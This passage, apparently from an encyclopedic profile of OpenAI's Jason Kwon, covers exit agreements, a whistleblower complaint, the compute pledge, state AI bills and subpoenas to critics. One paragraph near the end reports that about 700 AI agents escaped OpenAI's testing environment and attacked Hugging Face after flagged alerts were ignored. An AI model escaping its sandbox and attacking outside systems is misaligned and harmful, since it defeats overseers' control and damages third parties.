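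Five senators then asked for firmer commitments in a letter of 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove any other terms that could punish employees for speaking out, such as exclusion from tender offers.

Kwon replied for the company on 31 July, in a letter that also covered its safety commitments. On the first request, he pledged that OpenAI would not enforce the agreements except where they were mutual (NDTV, 2024). On the second, he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and said it had updated its documents to match its promise not to. That did not answer the senators, who had asked about the power to stop people selling their equity. The omission was strange, because the rules OpenAI had given employees in June already contained a better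 answer.

OpenAI's later share sales were more open to former staff. By the SoftBank tender offer of December 2024, the company had loosened its rules for former employees, according to Fortune (2024), and each participant could sell up to $10 million. More than 600 current and former employees reportedly took part in a much larger sale in October 2025, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). Neither account establishes whether OpenAI excluded anyone for refusing to sign an exit agreement. A stock-market listing would remove most of the company's control over who can sell, since shareholders could sell on the exchange once any initial restrictions ended. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Grinstein's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026).

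### Whether the terms were enforceable

Lawyers criticized the exit terms, but most of those quoted in the press did not say that a court would refuse to enforce them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" with its restrictions on sales but was far from the only private company to do so.

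The non-disparagement clause had a weakness under basic contract law. A contract usually requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering employees units they had already earned. OpenAI could reply that the units had always been conditional on a release. But that condition was for a release of legal claims, and an employee could argue that a lifelong promise not to criticize the company was a new demand and that OpenAI had given nothing in return for it. OpenAI's best answer would have been its right to decide what kind of release was acceptable. No court appears to have ruled on this.

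OpenAI excluded people who joined competitors from its official sales. One lawyer, who spoke to CNBC anonymously, saw a "plausible argument" that this penalized them for changing jobs. The Federal Trade Commission had just voted to ban such penalties nationally, but a federal court in Texas struck down the ban before it took effect. California's own law against non-compete agreements remained in force. OpenAI defended the separate sales by saying it had to give every seller in a tender offer the same information, including confidential details of its finances and its negotiations with Microsoft.

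### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In the summer of 2024, anonymous whistleblowers made a separate legal claim to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged employees from reporting to the authorities. Their lawyers publicized the complaint in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). Under SEC Rule 21F-17(a), a company may not impede someone from telling the agency about a possible violation of securities law. A company can break this rule without cancelling anyone's equity, so OpenAI's main defence in May did not answer the complaint.

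In a 1 July letter to the SEC's chair, the whistleblowers made four main allegations. They said the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements were secret. They also said employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers. Whistleblower Network News reported that the firm's fact sheet cited possible violations of three federal laws.

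The release that Vox published supports only some of these allegations. One paragraph expressly allowed employees to file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. OpenAI could reasonably cite that against the first two allegations. The fourth is stronger, because the same paragraph required the employee to waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. The SEC has penalized other companies for making employees waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI might have replied that another paragraph limited the waiver to money "from OpenAI", while the SEC pays awards from its own fund. The whistleblowers also sent the SEC other agreements, which may have had worse terms.

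Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint. He said OpenAI's practices appeared to have "a chilling effect on whistleblowers' right to speak up", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) then asked Altman for the revised agreements, the number of employees who had asked permission to talk to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation since 2023. The complaint has no known outcome. The SEC often keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence does not show that it cleared OpenAI or even that it investigated.

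### Protection for whistleblowers since 2024

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, would have made some of this easier for employees. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to use contracts to stop staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. It does not give them a general right to criticize their employer in the press, which OpenAI's non-disparagement clause was meant to prevent.

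Employees can still lose their jobs over confidential information. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing such material. The 2024 changes would not have protected them, because OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism but kept its secrecy rules. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

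## Kwon's public statements on AI safety and regulation

Kwon stated his public position on AI safety and regulation mainly in two letters from the summer of 2024 and a series of social media posts from October 2025. He wrote them as an officer of OpenAI, so they may not express everything he thought.

### The letter to five senators

In July 2024, five U.S. senators sent Altman a letter that was mostly about safety and security, not exit agreements. Kwon replied on 31 July, telling them that OpenAI was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". He also cited a new safety and security committee, which was then reviewing the company's policies, according to NDTV.

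Outsiders could do little to check such a general assurance. Murati's later testimony about the deployment safety board suggests that the protocols depended partly on individual executives.

The senators first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research. OpenAI had made that commitment on 5 July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Kwon replied that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. Altman repeated the pledge on social media the next day.

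| Statement | Computing power promised | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20 percent of what it had "secured to date" | Aligning superintelligence | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20 percent of what it "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20 percent of "the computing resources" | Safety across the company | None stated |

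Critics accused OpenAI of reinterpreting the pledge after the fact. The original text partly supports Kwon. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute", so the computing power was reserved for one problem rather than one team. However, the announcement described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Under Kwon's wording, those efforts could apparently count towards the 20 percent, even though a company that sells a chatbot has to do much of that work anyway.

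### What 20 percent was a percentage of

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips (an invented number) by July 2023. The pledge would cover 20,000 of them. If the company later had a million chips, it could meet the pledge with the same 20,000, or 2 percent of the total. Someone who had heard "20 percent of OpenAI's computing power" would expect 200,000.

The senators seem to have understood the pledge that way, since their question left out the words "secured to date". Kwon restored the limit in his reply with the words "had secured", but did not point out the difference. NDTV then reported the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, without the limit. Kwon's sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily miss what it meant, and he was answering senators who seemed to have misunderstood the pledge.

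The schedule was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with the Superalignment team who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, which in the example is 5,000 chips and half a percent of the later total. OpenAI could also have given 1 or 2 percent a year at first and left most of the commitment to the fourth year. On that last reading, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken the pledge. Kwon's phrase "multi-year period" sets no deadline.

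### Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

Most of the public evidence concerns the Superalignment team, and it reflects badly on OpenAI. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's leaders also repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. Kahn does not mention Kwon in connection with them. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month, about ten weeks before Kwon's letter was sent.

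According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share of computing power was around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of everything OpenAI had at the time, it cannot be compared directly with a promise about the computing power it had in 2023. Kahn's sources did measure the share against the 2023 total, but they were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or equity.

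This does not prove that OpenAI broke the literal pledge, because the team existed for about ten of the promised 48 months and other teams' work could count. But if OpenAI had meant to spend the full amount on controlling superintelligence, it is odd that it refused chips to its main team for that purpose when the team was so far below the limit. The senators had asked for details of what OpenAI was doing to meet the pledge. Kwon did not say in his answer how much the company had spent, though that figure could have settled much of the argument.

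### The letter against SB 1047

Three weeks later Kwon argued against California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made some of OpenAI's safety promises enforceable. The bill, introduced by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety protocol, test for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut a model down. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the state's attorney general.

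On 21 August 2024 Kwon wrote to Wiener on behalf of OpenAI to oppose SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024). He said OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but that the federal government should regulate them. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them. If states competed for the few people who understood these risks, he said, they would spread that expertise too thinly. He also said that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He said states could still legislate on narrower matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

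Kwon's argument about expertise is a good one. Few state officials could judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and fifty separate attempts to do so would be wasteful. His alternatives are less convincing. He pointed to voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order on AI and several bills in Congress. The bills he said OpenAI had endorsed would support a federal AI safety institute, access to research computing and AI education, but would not require companies to test their models. He also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, but a company cannot sign on to an executive order. OpenAI had signed the voluntary commitments that came before it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

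Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a statement from his office. He said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He agreed that Congress would ideally act, but said it had not done so and that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He added that leaving California would not exempt a company from the bill, which applied to anyone doing business in the state.

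Wiener was slightly unfair to Kwon, who had objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board. But Kwon did not argue against the testing or shutdown requirements. Wiener had the stronger argument about companies leaving California. However, his point about headquarters does not address a warning Kwon had quoted from Representative Zoe Lofgren that developers might not release models in the state. Withholding models would have been expensive for developers because California has so many customers.

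Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied the next day. They had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that SB 1047 mostly required what OpenAI had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul. The main difference was that companies would have to show the public they were keeping those promises, and could face consequences if they did not. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, which, if true, would count against Kwon's claim about "every stage of our process". They also contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

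This is the most damaging objection to Kwon's letter, because it does not depend on whether states or Congress make better regulators. If OpenAI was going to run the tests anyway, a law requiring them should have added only a modest burden. Kwon left two possible replies out of the letter: that a voluntary commitment is easier to revise when the science changes, and that a state agency might interpret the same words badly.

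About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Kwon later said OpenAI had told its staff they were free to disagree with the company about the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that the state Senate had passed it by 29 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations. It is impossible to say how much Kwon's letter contributed to the veto, since other AI companies and several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill.

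### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became the transparency law that took effect in January 2026. While the legislature was debating the bill, OpenAI subpoenaed some of its own critics in its litigation with Musk. One was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff. Encode had worked on SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In October 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill, Calvin wrote publicly that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Decoder reported that he believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it.

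Kwon replied in a post on 10 October, and OpenAI referred Fortune (2025) to it when the magazine asked for comment. He said Encode had entered an ongoing lawsuit on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", and that subpoenas were a routine way of finding out. He suggested that the deputy was probably a part-time process server and said the law firm's vendor had phoned Calvin beforehand. Kwon then published the full list of nine requests so that people could judge for themselves.

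The list of OpenAI's requests to Encode, reproduced in *OpenAI #15* by the blogger thezvi, did not help Kwon much. Five requests concerned links with Musk or his associates, sometimes along with Meta and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Another concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three were not limited to these subjects. In them, OpenAI asked for information on all of Encode's funding sources, everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance, and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

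Calvin had already conceded that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and Musk, so the dispute was mainly about the requests on governance and SB 53. In a second post, Kwon said that "all" was standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. Litigation often works that way, but Calvin said his side had sent a written objection and OpenAI had never replied. If so, the two sides never negotiated to narrow the requests. Kwon described the lawyers' exchanges as civil and said Calvin's side had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest.

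The explanation fits even less well with the subpoena to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a three-person watchdog group. Johnston said that he and his group had no part in Musk's case, yet OpenAI had demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had spoken to about its restructuring. Kwon answered that the group was newly formed and had campaigned in support of Musk's position, and that its subpoena did not mention SB 53. But many people opposed the restructuring without Musk's help. On that basis, OpenAI could subpoena almost any organized critic, and a group this small has to pay lawyers to respond even if it has nothing to hide.

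Kwon also wrote of SB 53, "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards." OpenAI's conduct was milder than in 2024, when he stated his opposition in a subject line. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) recommended avoiding duplication between California's rules and others, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which OpenAI intended to sign. Calvin said the letter's recommendations would have gutted the bill by waiving its requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. If that is fair, Kwon was right only in the sense that OpenAI had not asked Newsom to reject the whole bill.

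### Policy work and safety incidents in 2026

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that Dean Ball would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a new policy team called Strategic Futures and report to Kwon. Ball had been a senior AI adviser in the White House and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies, governments and society should relate to one another. It may do useful work on catastrophic risk, but it is not an independent check on the company because Ball reports to Kwon, who is in charge of OpenAI's policy and legal affairs.

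That summer OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Altman that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and both times the company had let the evaluations continue. Casar also complained that OpenAI had not said how it had classified the models' risk beforehand or whether the required safeguards were in place. The letter does not mention Kwon, and nothing published connects him with the decision to keep testing. But Kwon's 2024 assurance about rigorous protocols was a poor forecast, because the failure happened during testing, well before any release.

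OpenAI changed its public position on regulation after the attack. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law OpenAI had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September it called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before adjourning. The company wanted common testing requirements, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

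OpenAI issued these statements in its own name, so they are weak evidence of Kwon's personal views, though as head of policy he probably had a hand in them. In his own letters and posts he consistently preferred national rules to state ones, and between 2024 and 2025 he moved from opposing a California bill to saying that OpenAI had only wanted to harmonize one. OpenAI's call for federal legislation fits what he wrote to Wiener, although he mostly cited voluntary commitments and OpenAI now wants binding duties. The request to California is harder to reconcile with his 2024 letter, in which he said that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. Kwon does not appear to have explained publicly whether he has changed his mind.
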